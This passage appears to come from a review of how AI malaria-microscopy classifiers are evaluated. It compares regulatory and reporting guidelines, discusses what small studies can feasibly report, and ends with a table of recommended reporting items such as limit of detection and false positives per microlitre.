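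The IMDRF draft is the most detailed of these general texts, though it is neither binding nor final. It recommends representative data, independent test sets, stress tests, evaluation of the human and the device together, and a label that gives the test conditions, known limitations and subgroup results. Its list of example metrics is less helpful for malaria because it includes accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC without specifying whether to count cells or patients, and omits the limit of detection and false positives per volume. The regulators ask for metrics that suit the intended use, but the developers of a cell classifier could report every classification metric on the list without testing patient-level diagnosis.

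The 2015 version of STARD, the standard reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, calls for a cross-tabulation of the new test's results against the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of a different diagnostic task, found that many studies reported too few numbers to reconstruct that table. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items on the origin of the data, annotation, image processing, external evaluation and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors from using it.

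Other checklists suit other stages. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in clinics, and CONSORT-AI covers trials and adds items on the software version, human interaction and error analysis (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises both). *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* recommends QUADAS-C, an extension of QUADAS-2, for judging comparisons between assisted and unassisted readers. A paper can satisfy all of these and still omit the volume of blood examined, so malaria studies need a few items of their own.

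### What a small group can do

One objection to requiring a prospective study before publication is cost. Where malaria is uncommon, such a study can need more than a thousand patients, plus PCR, blinded readers and several clinics. A university group with one microscope cannot do that, so the requirement would stop useful work.

The objection is sound for the last three stages but much weaker for the first four. Forty uninfected patients and 20 heavily infected ones are enough for a first estimate of F, S and the LoD. Researchers who start with a public dataset can at least group it by patient. Von Bahr and colleagues excluded 58 papers from their review because the papers had no result for the whole sample. Adding one would often have required more analysis and a few dozen uninfected slides, not a clinical trial.

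A small study should not claim a sensitivity it cannot support. *Diagnosis of Plasmodium infections using artificial intelligence techniques versus standard microscopy* reports 100% sensitivity for the miLab among 408 samples, but only 11 were positive, and the 95% interval for 11 out of 11 has a lower bound of 74%. Two of the 11 were counted as positive only after the device flagged them and a pathologist looked again, which favours the device. The study provides useful evidence on specificity, with no false positives among 397 negative samples.

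Delahunt and colleagues argue that an algorithm that falls short of clinical requirements can still be worth publishing if others can build on it. The next group learns more from an honest LoD estimate of 800 p/µL than from a cell accuracy of 99%. Small groups could also share test slides, so that only one reference laboratory has to collect light infections.

The table lists what to report. The last column shows what is reasonable to expect from a small development study.

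| Item | What to report | Small study |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients, setting, smear type, reader's role, claimed LoD and specificity | Yes |
| Software | Version, object cut-off, decision threshold, date frozen | Yes |
| Patients | Infected and uninfected people at each site, how they were enrolled, exclusions, recent treatment | Yes |
| Data split | Patients in the training, tuning and test sets, and sites kept out of development | Yes |
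| Blood examined | Median and range of µL per patient, and the assumed cell counts | Yes |
| False positives (F) | Mean, SD and highest value per µL among uninfected patients | Yes |
| Parasites found (S) | Mean and SD among infected patients, by species | Yes |
| Estimated LoD | Value, formula and target specificity | Yes |
| Reference test | Method, readers' qualifications, blinding, handling of disagreements | Yes |
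| Failed scans | Number, and the results with failures counted as errors | Yes |
| Patient results | Counts of true and false positives and negatives, with 95% intervals | Yes, as preliminary |
| Sensitivity by density | Separate bands, with the number of patients in each | If numbers allow |
| Human review | Results before and after review, number reviewed, reviewers' training | If used |
| Species | Confusion matrix, including missed infections | If claimed |
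| Parasite counts | Bland–Altman limits and share within 25% of the reference | If claimed |
| Results by site | Sensitivity, specificity and threshold at each clinic | No |
| Monitoring | Measurements, limits and the person responsible | No |
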